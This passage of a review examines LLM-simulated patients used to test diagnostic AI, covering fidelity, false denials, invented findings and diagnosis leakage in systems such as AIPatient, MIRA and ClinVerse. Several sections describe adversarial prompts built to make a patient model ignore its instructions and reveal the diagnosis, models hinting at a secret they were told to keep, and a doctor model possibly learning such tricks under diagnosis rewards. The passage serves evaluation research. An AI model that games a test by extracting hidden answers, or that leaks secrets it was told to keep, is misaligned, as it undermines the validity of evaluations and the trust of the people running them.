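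The gap also appears in notes about new complaints, which may be more thorough than notes about those patients, who were long past treatment. In *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test*, a study of people tested for possible bowel cancer, English family doctors recorded a median of one symptom where patients reported five. *Patients without records and records without patients* found that only 28 of the 2,637 symptoms patients mentioned at rural Chinese clinics reached the electronic record.

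Doctors also tend not to write down that a symptom is absent. *The gap between guidelines and clinical practice in cancer-related fatigue management*, a systematic review, reports that none of the studies that checked found a record stating that a patient did not have fatigue. If a chart doesn't mention fatigue, the patient may or may not have had it, and may never have been asked.

The omissions follow a pattern that limits the harm they do. *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer* compared video recordings of British consultations with the doctors' notes. Doctors almost always wrote down "pain" but often left out "discomfort", and they recorded short, well-defined descriptions better than vague or figurative ones. A simulated patient is therefore less likely to deny the most obvious clue than a milder one. Milder clues still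 matter when the tested model has to choose between two similar diseases.

### The price of "I don't know"

A simulated patient can instead admit that it doesn't know. The simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) answers from a profile with labeled fields and says that anything else is uncertain or unknown. Three annotators checked all 265 of its turns in 45 conversations and found that two (0.75%) contradicted the profile. That rate is very low, but labeled fields are easier to answer from than a hospital note, and a patient that says "I don't know" has fewer chances to contradict its profile.

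The answer is implausible for many questions. Ms Brandt might not know whether her grandfather had heart trouble, but she knows whether her own chest hurts. The answer also doesn't help the tested model rule out a disease.

Saying that information is unavailable can even act as a hint. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at Microsoft in which a "gatekeeper" model answers questions and supplies test results from published cases. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available" when the case had no answer. The researchers found that this revealed which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed, and discouraged the tested doctor from pursuing valid ones. A simulated patient that says "I don't know" whenever the record has no answer would give the same hint, while one that says "no" hides it, because the tested model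 can't distinguish a symptom recorded as absent from one that was never recorded.

To solve this problem, Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent findings consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, some with real findings and some with invented ones, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. None of them gave away the diagnosis. Nobody knows whether the invented findings were true of the real patients, so the review could not check this. The gatekeeper also has access to the final diagnosis, so the findings it invents depend on its judgment of how that disease presents.

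The emergency-room test in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) takes the opposite approach. If the model requests a chest-pain investigation that the hospital never did, the software reports that no result is available but still charges for the request. This works better for tests than for symptoms, since the hospital may really not have done the scan.

*TeleMedBench* (2026) tries to separate the two situations. Its simulated patient has to consider whether a real person might not know, might not have noticed or might have forgotten, and when in doubt it says it doesn't know. It may add small details, such as whether an itch it is already describing still itches, but it may not add symptoms just because they are typical of a disease. This is probably the most natural of these rules, but it requires the model to make a judgment at every gap, so two runs of the same case may fill the same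 gap differently.

### DIPSY: one question, one disclosed fact

In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply classifying before answering to psychiatric interviews and let the patient reveal at most one fact per turn. Their patients come from 115 constructed profiles rather than hospital notes. The profiles cover 23 disorders, and each lists the symptoms, their duration and any other requirements for the diagnosis. Combining each profile with three invented personas gives 345 patients. For every item in a profile, a model writes in advance how that person would describe it in everyday words, without naming the symptom.

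When the doctor model asks a question, the patient model first gets a prompt with these descriptions and picks the one item the question is most directly about, or returns "none". A second prompt, used to generate the reply, contains that item, the conversation and some personal details, but not the rest of the profile. The first reply is always the patient's main complaint, so the doctor can open with "What brings you in today?" and get an answer. The State-Aware Patient Simulator might have refused to answer that question.

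Because only one item reaches the second prompt, the researchers can link each new piece of evidence to the question that drew it out. The design does not structurally prevent the patient from making up clinical information, although the researchers argue that it does. The second prompt leaves out the other items in the profile but names the patient's disorder. With only an instruction against it, a model playing someone with schizophrenia could still add a typical symptom.

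If the first prompt returns "none", the patient may say it isn't sure or hasn't noticed anything like that. Three South Korean clinical psychologists rated translations of 46 of the conversations on a five-point scale. The majority ratings averaged 4.85 for how realistically the profile described the symptoms, 4.65 for how realistic the patient's side of the conversation was, and 4.72 for fidelity to the profile. The most experienced psychologist's fidelity ratings averaged 3.93, while the other two averaged 4.87 and 4.75. That psychologist had counted it as a violation whenever the patient denied a symptom the profile didn't mention.

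Shin and colleagues kept the behavior. They point out that every profile fully meets the criteria for its disorder, so they treat any other symptom as absent. Denying such a symptom can help the doctor rule out other disorders but can never rule out the right one. This reasoning is sound for a constructed patient, whose profile is complete by definition. It would not cover the 50 hospital cases, where the record contains only what somebody wrote down. It also depends on the first prompt finding the right item.

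Whether the patient answers "no" or "I'm not sure" also affects the scores. At each turn, a judge model sorts symptoms into confirmed, denied and unknown, and the software uses this to list the diagnoses the doctor should still be considering. A clear denial of a required symptom removes a disorder from that list, while "I'm not sure" leaves it in. Two doctor models could therefore ask the same question, receive differently worded replies, and have their next guesses marked against different lists.

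The researchers ran all the interviews twice, first with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra as the patient and then with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated judge rated the Gemini patient more realistic in conversation (4.89 against 4.67) but less faithful to its profile (4.73 against 4.89). Its replies averaged 60 words, against 40 for the GPT patient. All five doctor models had shorter interviews with the Gemini patient, and GPT 5.4's average fell from 15.1 turns to 10.6. GPT 5.4's diagnostic accuracy also fell, from 73.9% to 69.6%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 71.1% to 73.6%, so the two swapped second and third place. With 345 patients, chance could explain a swap that small, but the shorter interviews across all five doctor models suggest that the two simulated patients disclosed different amounts of information, even with the same profiles and rules.

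## Looking up facts in a graph of hospital records: AIPatient

The DIPSY simulator can pick out one fact per question because Shin and colleagues wrote its patients as lists of separate facts. Hospital notes aren't written that way, so AIPatient, a simulator designed mainly for training medical students, uses a language model to convert real notes into separate, linked facts before any conversation starts. It then looks up each answer among those facts. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents offer potential* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIPatient works and how often it finds the right fact. Students interview the patient by typing, so a language model could easily take their place.

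### From a discharge summary to a graph

The patients come from MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified records from more than 40,000 people treated in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Yu and colleagues sampled 1,500 admissions to reflect the range of diagnoses in the collection. Some of the data, such as age and vital signs, was already in tables. The rest was in discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, extracted symptoms, medical history, allergies, family history and social history from these summaries, with a separate prompt for each type of fact.

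The results went into a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as points (nodes) joined by labeled links. One summary contains the sentence "Both parents died from CVA's", where CVA stands for cerebrovascular accident, or stroke. In the graph this becomes a chain of two links:

patient → has family member → both parents → has medical history → cerebrovascular accident

The whole graph has 15,441 nodes and 26,882 links, or about 18 links per admission. That is little detail for a document that often runs to several pages. Details can also get lost in conversion. In the example, the two links record that the parents had strokes but not that they died of them, so they don't help if a student asks whether the patient's parents are still alive.

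### One question, six agents

Six agents, each a language model with its own prompt and job, handle each question. All six receive the question and the conversation so far. The paper's example question is "How long have you experienced soreness in your chest?"

1. The abstraction agent restates the question in general terms, as a request for the duration of a symptom.
2. The query agent writes a database query that looks for chest soreness in this patient's part of the graph and follows its link to a duration.
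3. The retrieval agent returns the linked nodes, "soreness in chest" and "6–8 months".
4. The checker agent decides whether this answers the question. If it doesn't, the system rephrases the question and tries again.
5. The rewrite agent turns the result into a sympathetic first-person reply that suits the patient's assigned personality.
6. The summarization agent updates a running summary of the conversation.

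In an earlier version of the paper, *AIPatient* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the system can retry up to three times before the patient says it doesn't know.

The main advantage of a graph over similarity search is that it attaches each duration to its symptom. The State-Aware Patient Simulator could answer a question about how long Ms Brandt had been breathless by giving the three weeks her ankles had been swollen, but a correct query to a graph can't make that mistake. However, the query has to match the way the graph stores the fact. If a student asks about strokes in the family and the query looks for a node called "stroke", it may miss one called "cerebrovascular accident", which an embedding search would probably have found.

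### Facts lost before the first question

Physicians labeled the facts in 100 cases so that the researchers could check the conversion. GPT-4 Turbo's extraction scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, counted here in facts rather than words. The 2024 version gives the precision as 0.94 and the recall as 0.84:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.94\times 0.84}{0.94+0.84}\approx 0.89$$

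With a recall of 0.84, the model missed about one labeled fact in six. Some of these misses may be matters of opinion, since the two physicians who labeled each case scored only 0.79 when their labels were compared in a similar way.

A fact lost at this stage can't be retrieved later, because the agents search only the graph, not the note. The checker can't detect the loss, since it compares the search result with the question and not with the discharge summary. Suppose the extraction misses the line in Ms Brandt's record about breathlessness when she lies flat. A doctor model asks about it, and the query finds nothing. If the system treats this as a failed search, she says she doesn't know. But one of the sample queries in the 2024 version turns a missing symptom into a denial, and a query like that would have her say she isn't breathless lying down.

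The State-Aware Patient Simulator also gives false denials, but mostly because nobody recorded the symptom, whereas here the hospital did. Comparing the patient's answer with the graph would show no error, so a proper check has to use the original note.

False entries cause the opposite problem. If the extraction adds a symptom the patient never had, the simulator will report it consistently, and the answer will again match the graph. In *AIPatient KG*, Fan and Yu (2025) released the graph and the test questions, so researchers with credentialed access to hospital data can look for such errors themselves.

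### What the 94.15% measures

To test the lookup, two researchers read the discharge summaries of 56 patients and wrote 524 questions with known answers. They then judged whether the system had retrieved the right answer. The full system was right 94.15% of the time, compared with 68.94% for a baseline without the graph or the agents' workflow. The researchers also tested partial versions, some of which lacked the worked examples of questions and queries included in the full system's prompts.

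| Setup | Overall | Symptoms | Medical history | Family and social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, no workflow | 68.94% | 64.29% | 53.45% | 13.33% |
| Graph, query agent alone | 82.62% | 88.80% | 25.81% | 60.00% |
| Graph, query agent, worked examples | 92.94% | 90.48% | 69.35% | 82.22% |
| Graph, retrieval and abstraction agents added, no examples | 81.41% | 85.71% | 25.81% | 60.00% |
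| Full system with worked examples | 94.15% | 91.20% | 87.10% | 85.56% |

The graph helped most with family and social history, where the baseline found hardly anything. Adding worked examples to the query agent then raised the overall score by about ten points, while adding the retrieval and abstraction agents raised it by only another 1.2. Without the examples, those two agents slightly lowered the score.

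Medical history is the exception to both patterns. All four graph setups without examples scored between 25.81% and 30.65%, well below the 53.45% of the baseline that had no graph. This is probably because a model must write the right query to find a fact in the graph, and medical conditions go by many names. With examples in the prompt, the two agents raised the score from 69.35% to 87.10%.

The overall figure of 94.15% is higher than the full system's score in any of these three categories because it also includes questions about allergies, vital signs and basic admission details, which nearly every setup answered perfectly. A doctor model taking a history would mostly ask about the harder categories.

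The score is also weak evidence of whether the simulated patient makes up facts. Every question had an answer in the record, so the test couldn't show how the patient responds when asked about something missing from the record. The researchers also graded what the system retrieved, before the rewrite agent turned it into speech.

### Ten answers in a row

An accuracy of 94.15% sounds high for one answer, but an interview has many. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance that all of $n$ answers are correct is $p^n$. For ten answers:

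$$0.9415^{10}\approx 0.55$$

So nearly half of all ten-question interviews would contain at least one wrong or missing answer. A more typical interview might have six questions about symptoms, two about medical history and two about family and social history. Given the full system's score for each category, the chance of answering all ten correctly falls to about 32%.

Errors are probably not independent, though, because a badly converted record will produce several wrong answers about the same patient, while a well-converted one may produce none. This concentrates the mistakes in fewer patients and makes flawless interviews somewhat more common than these figures suggest. It also helps model testers, who may be able to find the patients with badly converted records and remove them.

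The rewriting step can lose more information. Yu and colleagues gave the rewrite agent 32 personalities, covering every combination of high and low on five standard traits, and measured how much of the retrieved information was missing from the replies. The median loss was 2%, and losses ranged from 0% to 5.88%. If 2% of correct answers lose their content, the chance of ten good replies in a row drops from 55% to about 45%. Differences between personalities were not statistically significant overall. The test checked whether personality interferes with the facts, and later researchers have made realistic personas a goal in themselves.

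### New wording and new records

Two doctor models rarely phrase a question identically, so a fair simulator should give both the same fact. Yu and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of every question and found that wording had no significant effect on overall accuracy (p = 0.54). It did have a significant effect for medical history (p = 0.006), the category in which the system most needed help writing its queries. A doctor model could therefore miss a past operation because of how it worded a clear question. The researchers tested each paraphrase as a separate lookup. They did not ask one patient the same thing twice in a conversation, a test other researchers have since run on a newer simulator.

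The system also did worse on unfamiliar records. When Yu and colleagues applied it to 40 progress notes about breast and pancreatic cancer, accuracy fell to 81.04%. At that rate, only about 12% of ten-question interviews would be free of errors. They attributed the drop to the specialized language and complexity of cancer notes. A developer who moves the simulator to another specialty would have to measure its accuracy again.

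To protect privacy, the agreement covering MIMIC-III forbids sending patient data to ordinary online model services, so the researchers used cloud services that don't train on the data or ran models on their own machines. The same restriction presumably applies to the model being tested, because the simulated patient's replies contain facts from the records.

### Twenty students and a hidden typist

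The researchers also had 20 medical students compare AIPatient with trained volunteers who had no medical background. (The paper lists eight volunteers in one place and ten in another.) Each student took histories for two cases, doing each case once with AIPatient and once with a volunteer. All conversations took place through the same text page, which hid who was replying.

On a five-point scale, the students rated the program above the volunteers for believable emotion (4.37 against 3.74), for the absence of technical problems such as delays (4.39 against 3.79), and for improving their clinical reasoning (4.41 against 3.97). They also rated it slightly higher for following the case script without contradictions (4.32 against 4.08), but chance could explain that difference. In most areas of a checklist of what a good history should include, they collected at least as much information from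 the program as from the volunteers. Some students complained that its replies were wordy and that it struggled with unusual questions.

These ratings are decent evidence that students find the program believable and useful, but poor evidence that its answers are correct, because a student taking a history doesn't normally have the patient's record. A rating for following the script therefore measures whether the replies seemed consistent. If the simulated patient falsely denied being breathless, the student would have no reason to doubt it.

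The comparison also put the volunteers at a disadvantage. They had to express pain and worry by typing, without an actor's voice and face, and software will always do better than a typist on a question about delays. Every student also saw each case twice and already knew much of the answer the second time, which makes the checklist results harder to interpret. No language model played the doctor, so the study provides no evidence of predictive validity for testing models.

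### Labeled fields and the 0.75% figure

The simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* contradicted its profile in 0.75% of replies, compared with an error rate of nearly 6% for AIPatient. Each profile is built from emergency-department records in the newer MIMIC-IV collection and has separate fields for basic details, the present illness and background such as family history. The present-illness field lists the symptoms asked about in the emergency department and whether the patient confirmed or denied each one. The simulator receives the profile directly, so it doesn't need to query a database and can distinguish a denied symptom from one that nobody asked about.

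The two error rates also measure different things. The annotators looked for contradictions, so they would presumably have accepted "I'm not sure" even when the answer was in the profile, whereas AIPatient's graders marked a missing answer as wrong. But the audit covered the patient's finished replies, which AIPatient's main test did not. At a contradiction rate of 0.75%, about 93% of ten-reply conversations would never contradict the profile, again assuming independence.

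The researchers had also told their simulator to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like and when it began. A reply such as "My belly feels weird" fits almost any abdominal complaint, so the low error rate may come partly from the patient saying so little. The audit also doesn't rule out other faults. Two physicians who read ten complete conversations found the vagueness plausible, but noticed that patients sometimes revealed a symptom abruptly near the end or offered their own theory of the cause. One patient suggested that its trouble was related to an earlier blood clot. Such a reply can agree with the profile and still give the doctor model a large hint.

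As with AIPatient, converting the hospital record into profile fields may have introduced errors. The annotators would not have caught them because they compared replies only with the profile.

### Does looking facts up reduce invention?

*A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients in Clinical Communication* (2026) tests this more directly. Its simulated patient has five agents. One splits the case report into small units and has a language model select the relevant ones for each question. Another checks the reply before the user sees it. The researchers compared this patient with a single model that also had the case report, and both systems used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Five dentists judged the replies on dental cases without knowing which system had written them.

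The dentists looked for replies that were medically inaccurate and based on information from outside the case report. They found these in 1.28% of replies from the five-agent patient and 4.72% from the single model, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy on the case itself was 96.15% with five agents and 97.44% with the single model, a difference that chance could explain.

This is some evidence for retrieval, but the comparison changed several things at once. The five-agent patient had a second model checking its replies and a much more detailed personality in its prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that the prompts weren't matched. They also counted only invented details that were medically wrong, so a made-up toothache that fits the disease would not count, although it could easily mislead a doctor model.

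Selecting facts for each question didn't reliably stop the patient from revealing too much, either. When an automated doctor interviewed the patients until it had all the information, it needed an average of 13 turns with the five-agent Qwen patient and 7.5 with the single model. But it needed only 6.3 when DeepSeek-V3 ran the same five agents. The choice of model seems to have affected how quickly the patient disclosed information at least as much as the retrieval did.

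Li and Lutfi (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, reviewed 39 studies and report hallucination rates from 0.31% to 5%. The lowest rate came from a Qwen model that its developers fine-tuned, or trained further, on medical dialogues. This cut its rate from 3.71% to 0.31% in conversations of up to five rounds. Only about 30% of the studies included a comparison or control, and the studies measured such different things that Li and Lutfi decided against pooling the results. Their comparison of techniques lists accuracy scores for graph-based patients, including AIPatient, but no hallucination rate.

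## Checking a simulated patient for contradictions and leaks: the MIRA study

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built a simulated patient to test MIRA, a program based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that interviews patients, orders tests, prescribes drugs and admits people to hospital inside a mock records system. They graded the patient's finished replies, checked its conversations for leaked diagnoses and tried to trick it into revealing them. The AIPatient researchers, by contrast, mainly graded the facts their system looked up, before the patient had put them into words.

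The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV. Each patient had arrived at a Boston emergency department with one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. Two groups of doctors also worked through 311 of the cases: four board-certified physicians, and a mixed group of four residents and two specialists. MIRA named the right diagnosis in 87.8% of these cases, the board-certified group in 78.1% and the mixed group in 71.1%. MIRA and both groups took the patient's history by chatting with the same simulator, so the comparison depends heavily on how well it simulates a patient.

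### A patient with no search step

The patient model receives the patient's main symptom, a list of the patient's medicines and one section of the hospital's discharge summary. That section, the history of present illness, describes how the complaint began and developed. The model has no tools and does not search for information, because the whole section is already in its prompt.

The supplement, published under the same title (Kather, 2026), contains that prompt. Under its rules, the patient speaks like a layperson, answers closed questions without adding anything, and answers open ones in one to three sentences without telling everything at once. The section may mention scans or treatment from later in the hospital stay, but the patient must never reveal these.

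The paper and the prompt differ on how the patient should handle gaps in its record. According to the paper, if a question goes beyond the record, the patient says it doesn't know. Under the prompt, the patient gives that answer only for details such as an unrecorded dose, and denies any symptom the record doesn't mention. The model follows the prompt, so this patient probably makes the same kind of false denial as the State-Aware Patient Simulator.

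### When a record needs searching

The study does use retrieval, but for the doctor's tools. MIRA can choose from 246 blood tests, and the software gives it the full list. There are more than 80,000 procedure codes, too many to list, so MIRA describes a procedure and an embedding search returns up to ten candidates.

Patient records differ in length in the same way. A history of present illness is usually a few paragraphs long, so a search saves little and may miss something. If the prompt had included Mr Dolan's whole script, the model would at least have had the detail about his dark urine available when the doctor asked about changes. Search makes more sense for records like the Stanford ones, which have hundreds of notes per patient.

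Ferber and colleagues did select from the record, but once per case instead of once per question. Software extracted the history of present illness from each discharge summary, and the simulated patient had no access to the other sections during the conversation. This left out too much for pancreatic cancer, because many of these patients had arrived with scan or biopsy results from elsewhere, which the section did not always include. The researchers therefore had a language model collect such results in a separate file that MIRA and the physicians could open.

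Retrieval would limit what the patient can reveal even if the record were short. In the MIRA study, only the prompt's instructions limit this, so the researchers had to test how well the model followed them.

### The same question in other words

For the consistency test, the researchers sampled ten conversations per disease from MIRA and from each group of physicians. They picked questions at four points in each conversation, from early to late, and a language model reworded each question without changing its meaning. The researchers then started a fresh copy of the patient, gave it the conversation up to that point, and asked the reworded question. For example, if a doctor had asked Ms Brandt whether she took any painkillers, the copy might be asked what she uses for pain.

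This produced 622 pairs of answers, 300 of them from MIRA's conversations. A physician and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) separately compared the two answers in each pair with each other and with the record.

| Comparison | Physician | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers agree | 618 of 622 (99.4%) | 615 of 622 (98.9%) |
| Original answer agrees with the record | 583 of 587 (99.3%) | 576 of 585 (98.5%) |
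| New answer agrees with the record | 583 of 588 (99.1%) | 574 of 587 (97.8%) |

The last two rows have smaller totals because some answers, such as a plain "thank you", had no medical content to check.

The physician and the judge gave the same verdict on 99.5% of the pairs in the first row. That percentage alone is weak evidence that the judge works, because they flagged so few pairs that they would have agreed on 98.2% even if they had never flagged the same one. The counts are better evidence, since they imply that the judge flagged all four pairs the physician flagged, plus three more.

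If 99.3% of answers agree with the record and errors are independent, about 93% of ten-answer conversations would agree with it throughout. At the judge's lowest figure, 97.8%, about 80% would. The corresponding estimate for AIPatient was 55%, but its graders counted missing answers as wrong, while the MIRA judge accepted omissions.

The judge also accepted details that were not in the record, because its instructions define agreement with the record as the absence of contradiction. If Ms Brandt said her chest hurt when she climbed stairs, her answer would pass, since her record neither mentions chest pain nor rules it out. A denial would pass too. The physician may have applied a stricter standard, since the paper counts an answer as inconsistent if any detail does not match the patient's history.

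Comparing the two answers catches some of these inventions. If Ms Brandt reports chest pain when asked one way and denies it when asked the other way, the pair fails. Since almost no pairs failed, the patient rarely gave opposite answers to the same question. But it could still have invented the same plausible symptom both times, or mentioned an extra symptom in only one answer, which the judge's rules allow.

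The copy isn't given the original patient's answer to the question. The test therefore shows that wording hardly affects the reply, but it doesn't cover a doctor asking the same patient the same thing twice in one conversation.

### No leaks in 933 conversations

To look for leaks, a physician read all 933 conversations. Each of the 311 cases had one conversation with MIRA and one with each group of physicians. Ferber and colleagues define an *information leak* as revealing the diagnosis or another diagnostic conclusion in the history that the patient could not have known on arrival. They separately counted *prior workup disclosure*, in which the patient reports something from before the visit, such as a scan, a biopsy or a referring doctor's suspicion.

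The physician found no leaks and 31 prior workup disclosures (3.3%). When none of $n$ conversations contains a leak, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the leak rate is

$$1-0.025^{1/n}$$

For 933 conversations, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.4%. It assumes that the conversations are independent, but each record appears three times. If leaks depended entirely on the record's content, the study would in effect have only 311 observations, and the upper limit would be 1.2%, which is still low.

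The researchers then tried to make the patient leak. They wrote eleven prompts that demanded diagnoses outright, told the model to disregard its instructions, claimed authority, or disguised the request as play. They gave each prompt to 80 patients, ten per disease, and found no leaks in the 880 replies. The check is useful because, although a doctor is unlikely to talk to a patient this way, a model trained with rewards for correct diagnoses might learn to.

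The patient disclosed earlier tests in 119 of these replies, all from 11 of the 80 cases. One patient with pneumonia and one with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) did so in response to all eleven prompts, while most patients never did. What the patient reveals therefore seems to depend mainly on the record, not on how cleverly the doctor asks. The researchers had replaced mentions of the diagnosis in the reports with blanks before the simulations began, which probably helps explain the absence of leaks.

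### A zero that depends on the definition

A simulated patient might say that the family doctor saw a mass on the pancreas and suspects cancer. Under the study's definitions, this is a prior workup disclosure, not a leak. The researchers argue that a real patient would know this, and they are right that hiding it would make the simulated patient less realistic. But disclosing it also gives the tested model most of the answer. If such disclosures counted as leaks, the leak rate would rise from zero to 3.3% overall, and to 22.2% for pancreatic cancer (14 of 63 conversations).

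Ferber and colleagues also point out that MIRA and the physicians could look up earlier results anyway, but this is true only for pancreatic cancer, the one disease with a lookup file. The other 17 disclosures came from patients with urinary tract infections or pulmonary embolisms, and the only remaining argument for these disclosures is that they are realistic.

The definition of a leak hardly affects the ranking in this study. The patient made eight of these disclosures to MIRA and seven to the board-certified physicians, so they can't explain why MIRA got 30 more diagnoses right. The definition matters much more when comparing simulators. Leak rates from other studies, some of them far higher, are hard to interpret without knowing whether they include what a referring doctor said.

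Neither count includes over-disclosure, so a patient who recites every symptom at the first question would not be counted as leaking. In a separate analysis by Kather, software split the patient's side of 80 conversations with MIRA into 1,344 statements, and a physician and a language model each marked those that helped establish the diagnosis. For each disease, fewer than half of the statements helped, and the useful ones were generally spread through the conversation, although with appendicitis they had all appeared by the halfway point. This makes it unlikely that the patient discloses too much early on. It doesn't show that the patient talks like a real one, because nobody ran the same analysis on real emergency patients.

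### A patient who is too orderly

The *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, shows that the researchers ran the consistency and leak tests because one referee asked for them. A second referee worried that MIRA's performance may benefit from a "leakage of coherence". Doctors write discharge summaries once they know the outcome and shape them into a coherent account, so a patient built from one is what the referee called a "perfect historian". Searching for revealed diagnoses can't detect leakage in this third sense.

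The consistency test doesn't resolve this objection either. A perfect historian would give the same answer however the doctor worded the question, so the referee would have predicted a score of about 99.4%. The score is strong evidence that the simulator responds to different doctors in the same way, but real patients forget things and change their stories, so if anything it counts slightly against the simulator's realism.

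Ferber and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write in the paper that the simulated patients may be more structured than real emergency patients and may not capture their hesitations, omissions and inconsistencies. In their reply to the referee, they add that there is no accepted measure of how orderly real patients are, and that doctors shape the story too. They cite a study in which emergency patients spoke for an average of about 12 seconds before being interrupted. This is a fair point about conversations, but it gives little reason to think that real patients' accounts are as orderly as a discharge summary.

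They also changed the patient's behavior in six ways and had MIRA diagnose 80 cases under each. The patient was anxious, sure of being healthy, worried because a friend with similar symptoms had cancer, able to speak only German or only French, or of a different sex. Accuracy fell under all six conditions, by 1.2 points with the anxious patient and by 10.0 with the change of sex. No drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers conclude that MIRA's performance is stable. But with 80 cases per condition, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance, and the 10-point drop is about as large as MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians. None of the six conditions included a patient instructed to be vague, forgetful or inconsistent, which was the referee's concern.

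### The same patient for everyone

The researchers also argue that if the simulated patient was too orderly, this would affect MIRA and the physicians equally, because they all interviewed the same patient. This answers a charge of unfairness well, since nobody could interpret the difference in scores if MIRA had interviewed a clear patient and the physicians a confused one.

But meeting the same patient doesn't mean benefiting from it equally. Let $S_M$ and $S_P$ be the accuracy of MIRA and the physicians with the simulated patient, and $R_M$ and $R_P$ their accuracy with real patients. The simulator raises MIRA's score by $b_M=S_M-R_M$ and the physicians' by $b_P=S_P-R_P$. MIRA's lead with real patients is then

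$$R_M-R_P=(S_M-S_P)-(b_M-b_P)$$

Equal conditions make $S_M-S_P$, which was 9.7 points against the board-certified group, a fair measurement, but they don't show whether $b_M$ equals $b_P$. Suppose, for illustration, that the orderly patient adds 15 points to MIRA's score and 5 to the physicians'. MIRA's lead with real patients would then be 9.7 − (15 − 5) = −0.3 points, which puts the physicians slightly ahead.

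The difference could favor either the physicians or MIRA. Physicians have years of practice with muddled stories, and they can normally see and hear the patient, which the chat window prevented. MIRA doesn't get tired or have other patients waiting, so its performance might suffer less than a hurried doctor's when the patient rambles. The study can't show which side would benefit, because no one in it interviewed a real patient.

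In the MIRA study, equal conditions affected MIRA and the board-certified physicians differently. Both could find out which medicines patients were already taking by asking them. MIRA entered 95.2% of these medicines into the mock records system, while the physicians entered 12.5%, even with credit for writing "continue home medications". In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers attribute the gap mainly to the way busy emergency doctors usually divide up and postpone this paperwork, and they agree that it shouldn't count as better clinical performance. The physicians' working habits could also have affected how they questioned a simulated patient, and so their diagnoses.

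An expert reacting to the study for Science Media Centre España (2026) listed reliance on a simulated patient among its main limitations and called for large-scale real-world testing. The researchers told the referee that the definitive test would be a prospective study in real clinical work, or one with standardized patients. The referee accepted the paper's new checks but said that only a prospective trial could fully remove the limitation.

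## Keeping the diagnosis out of the simulated patient's reach: ClinVerse and STAGE-Med

The MIRA patient revealed no diagnoses in 933 conversations, but Ferber and colleagues had first blanked out mentions of the diagnosis in the reports. Many other simulators are given the diagnosis and told not to reveal it. *Doctorina MedBench*, for example, instructs the patient to answer only what the doctor asks.

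### A secret word in a story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how well models follow that kind of instruction. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word did not appear in any story. But when each model later read two of its own stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret, five of the seven were right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One story written with "violin" as the secret described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

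A stricter instruction to avoid anything associated with the word didn't solve the problem. Most models then avoided the secret so strongly that the guesser usually picked the wrong story, so reversing its choices would usually give the right answer.

Patients' replies are much shorter than stories, and Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, partly because the models kept generating the same few jokes. So a single reply probably reveals little. But a consultation contains many replies, all about the illness that the patient model is supposed to not reveal.

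Withholding the diagnosis from the model avoids this problem. The model can still guess it from the symptoms, but only using evidence that the doctor could also obtain. The psychiatric simulator in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* withholds individual facts in this way. The model that writes the replies receives a hidden fact only after the clinician has met a condition set for that fact and earned enough of the patient's trust. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when they are dismissive.

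### ClinVerse: one record, two components

*ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole record. Its simulated hospital, built for training and testing diagnostic models, has 150,000 cases from MIMIC-IV and an intensive-care database from Salzburg. The observable patient simulator, which talks to the doctor model, receives only what a patient could report: basic personal details, the main complaint, symptoms and medical history. It also receives an assigned personality.

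A second component, the latent patient simulator, holds the complete record, including the diagnosis and the test results. It never communicates with the doctor model directly. A controller sends the doctor model's questions to the observable patient and its test requests to a laboratory component, which retrieves the recorded results from the latent patient simulator.

Before each reply is sent, a self-check compares it with what the patient may know and with the evidence in the case, then revises or rejects anything privileged, unsupported or premature. If a doctor model asked Ms Brandt for her diagnosis, the patient model playing her would not have the last page of her record. If the patient model guessed heart failure anyway, the self-check should stop the reply.

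Dividing access to the record can lead a simulated patient to contradict it, as one conversation in Chen and colleagues' paper suggests. The admission examination of a 57-year-old stroke patient found subtle weakness on the right side, but the simulated patient denies any limb weakness in reply to the doctor model's question. A real patient might not notice weakness that slight, but the simulated one may have denied it only because the finding was in the part of the record it couldn't access.

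### Six hundred questions a patient should not answer

Chen and colleagues tested the two safeguards, divided access and the self-check, by putting six out-of-bounds questions to the patient in each of 100 cases. These were requests for the diagnosis, examination results or the complete medical record. The researchers repeated the questions with and without each safeguard, which gave 600 replies per setup.

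| Setup | Arbitrary disclosure | Test-related disclosure | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, no self-check | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Divided access, no self-check | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| One simulator, self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Divided access, self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

*Arbitrary disclosure* is the share of all replies that appear to contain anything privileged, including a stated diagnosis or an objective finding without support. *Test-related disclosure* is the share of replies to test questions that reveal examination results. *Refusal* is the share of replies that decline to answer or say the information is unavailable. Software assigned all these labels by searching for listed words, so it could miss a paraphrase such as "my heart isn't pumping properly".

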